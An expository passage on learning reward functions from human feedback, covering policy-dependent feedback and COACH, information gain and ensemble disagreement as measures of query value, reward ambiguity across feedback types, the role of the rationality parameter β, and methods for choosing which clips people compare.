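Using a reference set assumes that the right score for a clip is fixed. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action by itself or also by what the agent usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The workers learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

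The researchers had programmed each dog's three walks in advance, so the feedback had no effect on them. In the first two walks, bad dogs crossed the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. In the third walk, every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared the scores for the first step of the third walk, which was the same for everyone.

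| Behaviour in the first two walks | What the detour meant | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Decline | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The scores after bad behaviour differed clearly from those in the other two groups, but the difference between those two groups could have been due to chance. Scores also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20 points.

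Policy-dependent feedback could also explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, though they may also have been tired. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that helps to separate the two explanations. When an agent deliberately behaved worse after feedback became less frequent, people gave more feedback again, which tired people would have had little reason to do. However, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* reports that in earlier tests of TAMER, people's feedback became more positive, rather than less, as the robot improved. People probably judge both the action itself and whether it is an improvement.

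### How COACH uses this feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from feedback of this kind. It treats each signal as an estimate of the action's advantage:

Advantage = Q − V

Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes this action now and then follows its current policy. V is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from now on. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than the agent's usual behaviour.

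Suppose a dropped cup is worth 0, a rough landing 6 and a gentle one 10:

| The arm's usual behaviour | V | Advantage of a rough landing | Advantage of a gentle landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drops the cup | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Half rough, half gentle | 8 | −2 | +2 |
| Always gentle | 10 | −4 | 0 |

The rough landing has a value of 6 throughout, but it deserves praise at first and criticism later. Praise for the gentle landing gradually falls to zero once the arm achieves that landing every time.

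COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the signal. Zero feedback changes nothing, so a trainer can stop praising a behaviour once the agent has learned it. For a fast-moving robot, COACH allows for the trainer's reaction time by applying each signal to an action a fixed number of steps earlier. The signal also affects the actions before that one.

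TAMER instead treats each signal as an example of the action's fixed value, so weak praise can discourage the action being praised. The researchers showed this with a small wheeled robot. Using many quick rewards, they trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were present, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once more for this, and it started to move. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the robot's estimate of the value of staying still.

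The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the style of feedback COACH is designed for, so the demonstration shows what a skilled trainer can achieve but not how well ordinary people would do.

The researchers also ran simulations with different kinds of feedback. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs. When the feedback depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

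The dog experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage. A step that an agent always takes has an advantage of zero, but people gave the unchanged "alright" dogs average feedback of −18.3. They may have been comparing the detour with the shortest route, or frustrated that the dog ignored their earlier feedback.

### When a changed rating is information

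Suppose someone rates a robot arm 7 for setting a cup down roughly in the first week, when it drops most cups, and 4 for doing the same in the third week, when it usually sets them down gently. Both ratings may be sensible, because the same landing is progress in the first week and a step backwards in the third. The change would still appear as inconsistency in a repeat test and as a growing negative bias against a reference set. A reward model that fits both ratings as fixed scores would average them and lose the information about whether the arm was doing better or worse than usual.

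To check whether recent behaviour affects people's ratings, the designer can show half of them a middling clip after ten bad landings and the other half the same clip after ten good ones. If it does, the first group will rate the clip higher. When a single person's rating has fallen, the designer can ask them to compare clips. If they still prefer the rough landing to the same dropped cup, and a gentle landing to both, the standard behind their ratings has changed but their order of preference hasn't.

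The designer can then ask the person to compare two clips shown together, or use a method such as COACH that allows for changes in the person's standard. Either way, the system should record which version of the policy the person had been watching, because a rating of 4 alone doesn't show whether the person meant "bad" or "worse than usual".

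## Measuring how much an answer tells the learner

Even an accurate, unbiased answer adds no information if the reward model could already predict it. Information theory measures the information an answer adds in units called bits.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes/no answers are enough to single one out. When some possibilities are more likely than others, the entropy is lower:

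H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and one that always lands heads has none.

The information gain of a query is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward once the answer arrives. The easiest way to compute it is from the answer's side:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer given the reward)]

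The first term measures how uncertain the learner is about the person's answer. The second measures how uncertain the learner would still be if the reward were known, averaged (E) over the rewards it considers possible. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that comes from the person's errors.

Suppose four equally likely candidate rewards remain in the cup project, and a person's answers match the true reward 95% of the time.

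| Clip with the higher reward | Chance that the person picks A | H(answer) | H(answer given the reward) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A under two candidates, B under two | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 bits |
| A under three candidates, B under one | 72.5% | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 bits |
| A under all four candidates | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 bits |

In the last row, the person might still press the wrong button, but that mistake would not help the learner tell the four candidates apart. A pair of nearly equal clips can also score close to zero, because the learner could do little better than guess the answer even if it knew the reward.

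The gains in the table are averages over the possible answers. For the query that splits the candidates three to one, the answer "clip A" removes 0.32 bits of uncertainty, and the less likely answer, "clip B", removes 1.21 bits.

Information gain depends heavily on the person's accuracy. The query that splits the candidates evenly yields 0.71 bits when the person is right 95% of the time, but only 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy and 0.03 bits at 60%. At least 25 answers at 60% accuracy are needed to match one at 95%, so the number of answers can be a very misleading measure of how much information a project has gathered.

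The calculation needs a list of candidate rewards and a model of how people answer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal and colleagues, used a grid of coloured tiles in which the reward depended only on four colours, so 1,000 candidates covered the possibilities well. The researchers could compute the gain from a comparison exactly because it has only two possible answers. A demonstration has far more, so they estimated its gain from a small sample.

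Nobody can list every reward that a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers could represent. Designers of larger systems therefore rely on substitutes.

### Disagreement among reward models

A common substitute is ensemble disagreement. The designer trains several reward models on the same answers, each starting from different random settings, and measures how much their predictions differ. The models should agree where the answers determine the prediction and differ where they don't.

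*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives the usual formula, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This is the information gain formula with the trained models in place of the candidate rewards.

| Four models' predictions that the person will pick clip A | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits |
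| 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% | 60% | 0.16 bits |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

The first and third rows have the same average, but an answer would help to decide between the models only in the first. A single model's prediction of 50% can't distinguish the two cases. That prediction may still be useful alongside the disagreement between models. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which trained models to judge the steps of an AI system's reasoning, found the two measures complementary.

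Many systems instead take the standard deviation of the rewards that the models predict for one clip. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that this can be large even when the models make the same predictions about comparisons. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of a model's rewards doesn't change those predictions. For example, if one model scores clips A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11, both predict the same preference, but their scores for each clip differ by 10. Measuring the spread of the difference in reward between A and B avoids this.

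Ensembles also take a lot of memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten reward models built on a language model. Ten full copies would have taken up about 90 gigabytes, so the researchers trained ten small output layers on one shared copy, which took up about 9 gigabytes. The ten models still gave different rewards to the same responses, although they had learned from the same data.

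However, when ensemble members share most of a network, they also share its errors, which can hide uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested this with models that predict a robot's motion. Training the members separately made their uncertainty estimates about twice as good at the longest range tested, but the members were still overconfident by a factor of 5.2. The true outcome fell inside their stated interval 15% of the time, instead of the 68% it should have. The separate members also saw the data in different orders, so the lack of sharing may not explain the whole improvement.

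Disagreement can also fail to indicate error in unfamiliar situations, where a designer most needs it. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which also tested predictive models, the correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.68 in situations like those the task's own policy produced, but only 0.03 under random behaviour. A cup project could have the same problem if the arm landed the cup in a way that none of the clips showed. The reward models might then agree on a high score and all be wrong.

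*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* argues that the problem is built into the method. If training forces all the ensemble members to the same prediction, their disagreement can vanish even when the data leave real doubt. Otherwise, its size depends on the members' random starting settings, which the designer chose for other reasons. The paper accepts that an ensemble would give the right answer if its members were a faithful sample of the rewards that remain plausible, but ordinary training does not guarantee such a sample.

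These results concern different kinds of model, and only some concern rewards. They support using disagreement to rank queries in familiar situations, where the order matters more than the exact size of the disagreement. They give little reason to trust a claim that a particular answer was worth 0.3 bits.

### Measuring what changes after an answer

Another approach is to measure the ensemble's disagreement before an answer, retrain the models with the answer included, and measure the disagreement again. Metz and colleagues list this drop in uncertainty as a measure of informativeness in their framework, but a useful answer can also make the learner less certain.

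Suppose the learner is 90% sure that people prefer gentle landings to quick ones, and a person who is right 95% of the time chooses the quick one. The learner's confidence that people prefer gentle landings drops to 32%. Its uncertainty nearly doubles, from 0.47 to 0.91 bits, because it now favors quick landings but is less sure of them than it was of gentle ones. A designer who judged each answer by how much it reduced uncertainty would count this one as harmful, even if it had corrected a serious mistake.

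Ghosal and colleagues instead used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's beliefs moved. The surprising answer scored 1.40 bits on this measure. They show that the two methods give the same result when averaged over all possible answers to a query, so the choice between them matters only for scoring answers that have already arrived. A careless click can also move the learner's beliefs a long way.

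Retraining also changes the models at random, and with 700 answers this variation can easily hide the effect of one more answer. It is more practical to add a batch of 50, retrain several times with and without it, and compare the averages.

The learning curve, which plots how the reward model or the agent improves as answers come in, comes closer to measuring what the designer wants. But early answers almost always look more valuable than later ones, because there is more left to learn when they arrive. The designer can compare two batches fairly by adding each one to the same starting data. Even then, the curve can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the information in the answers, such as random variation between training runs.

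### How many rewards remain possible

Larian, Belsare and colleagues (2025) measured informativeness geometrically in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as gentleness and speed, and asked which weights are still compatible with the feedback. Scaling all the weights equally doesn't change which clip is preferred, so with two features each candidate reward is a direction, like a compass bearing.

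Suppose a person prefers clip A, which is 2 points gentler than clip B but 1 point slower. This answer rules out every reward under which B would score higher, which is half of the 360 degrees of possible reward directions. The person then prefers clip C, which is 3 points faster than clip D but 1 point rougher. Together, the two answers mean that a point of gentleness is worth at least half as much as a point of speed and at most three times as much, which leaves 45 degrees of possible directions.

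The researchers call the size of the remaining region the reward ambiguity. With more features, it becomes a volume in more dimensions. If all directions were equally likely at first and the person made no errors, shrinking the region to an eighth of its size would provide 3 bits of information. But people make errors, and if each answer completely rules out the rewards that conflict with it, a single wrong answer can permanently remove the true reward. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by making conflicting rewards less likely instead of impossible.

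Larian and colleagues compared kinds of feedback using a grid of six squares with two features. They generated 3 million random trajectories and determined which rewards would fit a very large amount of each kind of feedback. Comparisons left the smallest region of compatible rewards, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

The explanation is that all four kinds can be written as comparisons:

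- An emergency stop prefers a trajectory that halts to the same trajectory if it had continued.
- A demonstration prefers the best trajectory from some starting point to every other trajectory from that point.
- A correction prefers one trajectory to another from the same starting point, and neither has to be the best.
- A comparison can prefer any trajectory to any other.

The complete set of comparisons therefore includes every constraint that the other kinds of feedback could supply. The researchers proved that this set leaves a smaller region than complete sets of corrections or emergency stops do. For example, if someone stops the arm as it swings a cup towards a laptop, the stop provides no information about features that the arm didn't encounter on that trajectory.

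This ordering describes what someone could learn from every possible comparison. It doesn't rank the kinds of feedback by bits per answer, and no person could give 3 million answers. With realistic amounts, the researchers' own experiments on a simulated grid gave different orders:

| Measure | Most informative | Second | Third | Least informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region left by complete sets | Comparisons | Corrections | Demonstrations | Emergency stops |
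| Certainty about the reward, limited feedback | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Emergency stops |
| Quality of the policy, limited feedback | Demonstrations | Corrections | Comparisons | Emergency stops |

The learner's policy was nearly as good as the best policy after four demonstrations, but still fell short after 40 comparisons. A single demonstration rules out many possible reward functions. These demonstrations were also close to ideal, which people's demonstrations often aren't.

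*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found the same reversal with equal numbers of each kind of feedback. Five demonstrations left a smaller region than five of any other kind, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons again left the smallest region.

### Coverage of situations

Larian and colleagues' follow-up also shows how to measure coverage, which is how much of the range of relevant situations the feedback includes. A simple version for the cup task would count how many combinations of cup size, table height and arm speed appear in the clips. This count is easy to compute and needs no reward model, but high coverage doesn't guarantee useful feedback, since 700 clips could include every cup colour without helping the learner.

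The follow-up instead used constraint coverage. It listed every distinct constraint that any feedback in the training environments could supply, then measured the share that the collected feedback supplied. A program that chose environments and feedback to cover the most new constraints reached 100%. The same amount of randomly drawn feedback covered only a small fraction.

The researchers then tested the learned rewards in held-out environments. Rewards learned from the chosen feedback produced optimal or near-optimal policies, while rewards learned from random feedback did worse. But the program knew the true reward and could list all the possible feedback in advance. Neither is possible in a real project, so these results show how much good coverage helps, but not how to achieve it.

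Even constraint coverage counts every constraint equally, although some matter much more than others. In one set of environments, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, which carried by far the largest penalty. Training on randomly chosen emergency stops produced better policies than training on randomly chosen comparisons. The stops came mostly when the agent was about to enter the lava, while the two trajectories in a comparison rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

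The same paper proves that some ambiguity can remain after any amount of feedback in one environment. For example, if every cup in training is empty, no comparison can show how much people care about spilling. Answers about a single full cup could be more informative than another thousand about empty ones, even if the reward model appears to have nothing left to learn from its current clips.

### Testing whether the learner knows enough

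A designer who collects feedback until the learner's uncertainty is low could collect more than the learner needs, because some of that uncertainty may not affect its behavior. If every plausible reward leads the arm to set the cup down in the same way, more answers would make the reward estimate more precise without changing what the arm does.

Regret measures the uncertainty that does matter. It is the amount of reward that the agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Larian and colleagues scaled it as follows:

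Normalized regret = (best policy − agent's policy) / (best policy − random policy)

Each term is the average total reward that a policy earns. If the best policy earns 10, a random one earns 2 and the arm's policy earns 9, the normalized regret is 1/8, or 12.5%. The true reward is unknown, so the method draws many rewards that are plausible given the feedback so far and calculates the regret under each. The feedback counts as sufficient when the regret is below a chosen limit for at least 95% of the drawn rewards.

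The researchers compared this with two other tests. One stopped when the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the reward had fallen far enough, and the other stopped when the policy had not changed for several updates. They scored each test by F1, which combines how often the test was right when it indicated sufficiency with what share of the sufficient cases it detected. A perfect score is 1.

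| Test | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Unchanged policy | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The regret test beat the entropy test for every kind of feedback, but it performed well in absolute terms only for demonstrations. For emergency stops, it did slightly worse than waiting for the policy to settle.

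The comparison probably also put the entropy test at a disadvantage. Each score is an average over a range of thresholds, and the entropy test's thresholds required up to 60% of the possible fall in uncertainty. In the researchers' plot of average results, the fall stayed at about 25% or less, so it could rarely have reached many of those thresholds. Better thresholds might have narrowed the gap.

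Theory also supports the case for regret. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes a similar position, defining information gain as the reduction in the worst error that the learner could still make on its task. Under that definition, as with regret, an answer that settles an irrelevant detail has no value.

To compute regret, the system has to find the best policy for each plausible reward, which is quick in a small grid and slow for a robot arm. The result also applies only to the environments that the designer tests, so an arm that had no regret in tests with empty cups could still spill full ones.

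### Training with six kinds of feedback

The geometric results come from small grids and simple rewards. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues used neural networks and harder tasks: six simulated bodies that had to walk, run or swim, a robot arm that had to sweep an object into a hole, and three driving tasks. They simulated these kinds of feedback:

- **Ratings** from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons** of two segments.
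- **Demonstrations** by expert agents that had trained on the true reward.
- **Corrections**, in which an expert agent improved on a segment from the same starting point.
- **Descriptions**, which gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences**, which compared two such groups.

The researchers generated 10,000 items for each kind, compared with the 700 answers in the cup project. Segments were up to 50 steps long and came from agents at 20 stages of training, so they included both poor and skilled behaviour. The researchers repeated the main experiments with five separate datasets.

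With error-free feedback, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the expert agents in three of the ten environments. Agents controlling a swimming body or a four-legged one did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best for the swimmer.

Equal numbers of descriptions and comparisons did not give the learner equal information. Each description gave the true reward averaged over a whole group of moments, which a person might find hard to work out, while a comparison gave only the order of two segments.

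When the researchers trained on smaller random samples of the feedback, comparisons remained relatively effective, while ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse. They caution that they had built the rating scale and the groups from the full dataset, so the smaller samples may not represent what a project would get if it collected only that much feedback. Still, the kind of feedback that works best with 10,000 items may not work best with 700.

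Noise also affected the kinds of feedback differently. As the researchers added more of it, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions did. Yet moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar segments.

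The reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to the agent's performance. A simulated humanoid performed almost as well as the experts even though its reward model correlated only weakly with the true reward, while the four-legged body did poorly despite a high correlation.

Combining kinds of feedback that supply different information would be useful. Metz and colleagues tried averaging the predictions of all six reward models. For one running body, the average matched the best single kind, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than a typical single kind. They also tried giving less weight to models whose internal ensembles disagreed, but noted that these uncertainty estimates may have been unreliable. In a smaller early experiment, every pair of feedback kinds that didn't include corrections did better than either kind alone. Adding a kind of feedback can therefore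 help or harm, depending on what information it adds and how well the system judges its reliability.

### How a wrong β changes what the learner learns

In the Bradley-Terry formula, β represents that judgement of reliability. The right β can differ between kinds of feedback, because someone who is good at comparing landings may be clumsy at steering the arm.

Suppose a learner considers two rewards equally likely. The true reward is 1 higher for clip A than for clip B, the other is 1 higher for B, and the person picks B by mistake. At β = 1, the learner's probability for the wrong reward rises from 50% to 73%, an information gain of 0.16 bits. At β = 3, the same mistake raises the probability to 95%, a gain of 0.72 bits, which is more than four times as much.

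Ghosal and colleagues proved the general pattern. A higher β makes the learner more confident, and when a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward fits the answers best at any β. Guessing β too low therefore usually does less harm than guessing it too high.

The researchers also found that β affects which kind of feedback is most informative. Demonstrations provided the most information when simulated people were highly reliable, but comparisons provided the most when people were unreliable, even though both kinds of feedback had the same β.

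A demonstration can end in thousands of mediocre landings that fit nearly any reward, and someone who steers the arm almost at random will usually produce one of them. A comparison can show the person two landings chosen to distinguish between the plausible rewards, so even an unreliable answer can help the learner choose between those rewards. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons can therefore waste the demonstrations if people find them hard to give.

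A wrong β can also lead the system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, but the default was 1 for both. The default made demonstrations look more informative than they were and comparisons less so. Using the right values to choose queries greatly improved the learned reward. In another simulation, where the defaults were too high for every kind of feedback, using the right values to interpret the answers mattered more than using them to choose queries.

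To estimate β, the researchers gave people a known reward and asked them to act on it. In the cup task, a designer could ask people to steer the arm "as slowly as possible" and then to pick the slower of two clips. The designer would then fit a separate β to each set of responses. In simulations, 20 responses of each kind were enough to learn rewards about as good as those learned with the true β.

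Seven people then tried the method on the grid of coloured tiles, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the system could choose between the two kinds of feedback. Seven people are too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and someone acting on an assigned goal may be more or less careful than someone expressing their own preferences.

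Fitting β can even reduce the harm from some systematic errors, because the learner relies less on the affected feedback. In one test, simulated people were short-sighted and gave too much weight to extreme moments. Normalized regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with a fitted one, compared with 0.05 when the learner had an exact model of both biases. But fitting β did not help when people were too optimistic about what would happen next, because a single number can represent how often people err but not the direction of their errors.

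### When a misreading counts as information

Information gain is calculated from the learner's own model, which may be wrong about what people's answers mean. Suppose the reward model can represent only speed and gentleness, but a person dislikes the noise of the motors, which is loudest when the arm moves fast. Their answers will favour slow clips. Entropy will fall, the ensemble's predictions will converge, and the region of possible rewards will shrink around a preference for slowness, so the arm will stay slow even if someone later fits quieter motors.

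Even meaningless answers can appear informative. In the example with four candidate rewards, answers to two queries that each split the candidates evenly, but in different ways, reduce the uncertainty from 2 bits to 0.57. The reduction is the same whatever the answers are, so a person pressing buttons at random would produce it, as would a person whose real preferences match none of the four candidates.

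If the answers are random, collecting more may reveal the problem, because they will soon contradict each other. But consistent answers to a question the learner misinterprets may never conflict, so the designer needs a check that doesn't depend on the learner's confidence, such as a set of reference pairs kept out of training.

For each reference pair, the designer can compare the probability the reward model gave to the right answer before and after it learned from a new batch. If that probability rises from 60% to 80%, the model's prediction has improved by log₂(0.8/0.6), or 0.42 bits, on that pair. If the probability falls while the model's entropy also falls, the batch has made the model more confident and less accurate. In the motor example, this comparison would work only if the reference pairs included some fast, quiet movements.

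## Choosing questions people can answer and the learner needs

The system chooses which clips people compare, and this choice affects how good their answers can be. Suppose two clips show landings so alike that people pick the better one only 60% of the time, and the learner gives each answer a 50% chance. Its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. But nearly all of that uncertainty comes from people's errors, so the answer provides only 0.03 bits of information about the reward.

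| Pair of landings | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Information about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical (people are right 60% of the time) | 1.00 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Clearly different (people are right 95% of the time) | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

A system that asks the questions whose answers it is least able to predict would rank these two pairs equally. It could use much of its query budget on questions that people can't answer.

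### When a near-tie is worth asking about

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns language models, starts from the opposite intuition, that pairs with small differences in reward are the most ambiguous and therefore informative to ask about. Both views can be right, because a learner can predict a tie for different reasons.

Suppose the learner doesn't know whether gentleness makes up three quarters of the reward and speed one quarter, or the reverse. Clip A is 4 points gentler than clip B and 4 points slower. It scores 2 points higher than clip B under the first reward and 2 points lower under the second, so the clips tie on average. At β = 1, a person will pick the clip their reward favours 88% of the time, and their answer provides 0.47 bits of information about which reward is correct.

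Now suppose the clips differ by 0.4 points on each quality. The average is still a tie, but the gap is only 0.2 either way, so people will pick the better clip 55% of the time and each answer will provide less than 0.01 bits of information. A predicted tie is worth asking about when the plausible rewards disagree strongly about the pair, but not when they all rate the two clips about the same.

The calculation depends on β. If the system assumed β = 10 when the true value was 1, it would expect 0.47 bits from the nearly identical pair too. The pair with large differences also has a drawback: people must weigh gentleness against speed, and someone with no settled view may form a preference on the spot.

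### From volume removal to information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compared information gain with volume removal, then a popular way for robots to choose queries. Volume removal gives each candidate reward a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The "volume removed" is the total weight lost, and the system asks the query with the largest expected loss:

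Expected volume removed = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the person picks each clip, averaged over the candidates. The formula does not account for whether the candidates disagree with each other.

Two identical clips show the problem. Every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance, so every weight halves. The method counts this as half the volume removed, but the candidates' relative weights haven't changed and the learner knows nothing new. The researchers proved that no two-option query can score higher than this useless one. With four equally likely candidates and a person who is right 95% of the time, the two methods compare as follows:

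| Query | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A better under two candidates, B under two | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| A better under three candidates, B under one | 0.40 | 0.56 bits |

Volume removal had still worked fairly well in earlier studies. The researchers attribute this to the search being difficult, so that it often stops at a query that scores slightly lower but is more informative.

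For example, a robot may need to learn how fast a person wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 also splits the range at 5 and is much easier to make.

Information gain favours the easier question because it subtracts the person's expected uncertainty about the answer from the learner's. It needs no separate score for how easy a question is and takes about as much computation as volume removal.

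In simulations with 100 different rewards, choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning in all four environments, which included a driving task and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes, especially on the early queries, though only slightly fewer than with random queries.

The researchers then tested both methods with people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 queries from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020),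 a longer treatment of the subject, reports the same advantage.

Participants ranked the relevant features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so people without that preparation might find the queries harder. The rewards were also simple weighted sums of a few features.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared rules for choosing queries when the reward model is a neural network. On 12 simulated control tasks, the system chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and about 5% to 15% of the simulated answers were wrong. The researchers tried five ways of representing the reward model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least about as well as random choice with all five.

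Of the other two rules, one chose the pair with the least predictable answer, and the other chose the pair on which sampled reward models were most divided about which clip was better. With either rule, the two best ways of representing uncertainty did no better than with random queries. Counting how many models rate each clip higher ignores how confident their predictions are. If two models give clip A a 51% chance of being better and two give it 49%, the count is evenly split, even though all four probabilities are close to 50%.

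All five methods fitted a real crowd's answers poorly, so the advantage of information gain may not hold for groups of people who want different things.

Choosing better questions doesn't always make answering them feel easier. In Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying study, choosing queries that targeted gaps in the robot's knowledge had no effect on people's workload, but telling people which feature the robot was unsure about reduced it significantly.

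### Choosing a query step by step

A designer can combine these ideas into a procedure for the cup task.

1. **Generate candidates.** Pair up clips from the arm's recent attempts, and leave out any in which the cup is hidden or the clip ends before it stops moving. Thousands of pairs are affordable, because nobody has to watch them yet. Bıyık and colleagues used 500,000.

2. **Estimate the gain.** For each pair, calculate the information gain from an ensemble of reward models. Use an accuracy or a β measured on the people who will answer, because a guess that is too high makes near-ties look informative.

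3. **Subtract the cost of answering.** Suppose the designer is willing to spend 40 seconds of a person's time on each bit. One pair offers 0.5 bits and takes 4 seconds, which costs 0.1 bits and leaves 0.4. Another offers 0.6 bits but takes 12 seconds, which leaves only 0.3, so the quicker question is better. The gain already allows for expected errors, so subtracting a further penalty for them would count them twice.

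4. **Avoid near-duplicates.** If the system sends out queries in batches of 20, the 20 highest-scoring pairs may all ask nearly the same thing. In the example with four candidates, the best query provides 0.71 bits, but asking it again adds only 0.17. A query that splits the candidates differently adds another 0.71. The system should therefore choose one query at a time and score the rest on what they would add to those already chosen.

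5. **Let people say that they can't choose.** Keep "about equal" separate from "can't tell", which may only mean that the view was poor.

6. **Stop when the best query isn't worth its cost.** If the most useful remaining pair offers 0.08 bits and costs 0.1, stop asking.

For step 5, Bıyık and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula with δ, the smallest difference in reward a person notices. At δ = 1, the formula gives a 46% chance of "about equal" when two clips have the same reward and a 10% chance when their rewards differ by 3. In their simulations, offering the "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers. Learning from the "about equal" answers instead of discarding them also clearly helped in three of the four environments.

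The researchers also proved that the rule in step 6 is optimal when the system chooses queries by information gain. Later answers partly repeat what earlier ones provided, so if no single query is worth its cost now, no series of queries will be worth its total cost. They set the cost using 100 simulated people, then tested the rule with that cost on 100 others. It achieved nearly the best possible balance of information and cost.

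The proof assumes a fixed set of possible queries, but a robot arm that is still learning keeps producing new behaviour. If it starts sliding the cup onto the table instead of lowering it, a new pair may be far more useful than any of the old ones. In interactive training, it therefore makes sense to pause when the rule is met and check again whenever the policy changes.

The cost can also include how hard a pair is to interpret. Bıyık and colleagues tried a cost that was lower when the clips differed mainly in one feature. For example, someone comparing two landings that differ mostly in gentleness doesn't have to weigh gentleness against speed. But a system that asked only such questions would learn little about how people make that trade-off.

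### Choosing clips that look different

Another approach is to choose clips by how they look, without calculating what people are likely to know. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENIOR* that relying on uncertainty can lead a system to select clips in which the robot barely moves. Their method starts with random pairs of clips, keeps those in which the robot's hand covers the most ground, and then selects the pairs in which the hand's direction of movement differs most between the two clips.

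SENIOR also rewards the robot for exploring rarely visited places that resemble those in the preferred clips. The researchers added the whole method to two existing methods, PEBBLE and MRN, and tested it on six simulated tasks with doors, windows and handles.

| Method | Average success after a million steps |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 86% |
| MRN | 54% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 97% |
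| Best competing method | 70% |

On a door-locking task, MRN with SENIOR reached nearly 100% success with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Better queries account for only part of this gain. When the researchers removed either the query selection or the exploration, the other still beat plain MRN, but the two worked best together.

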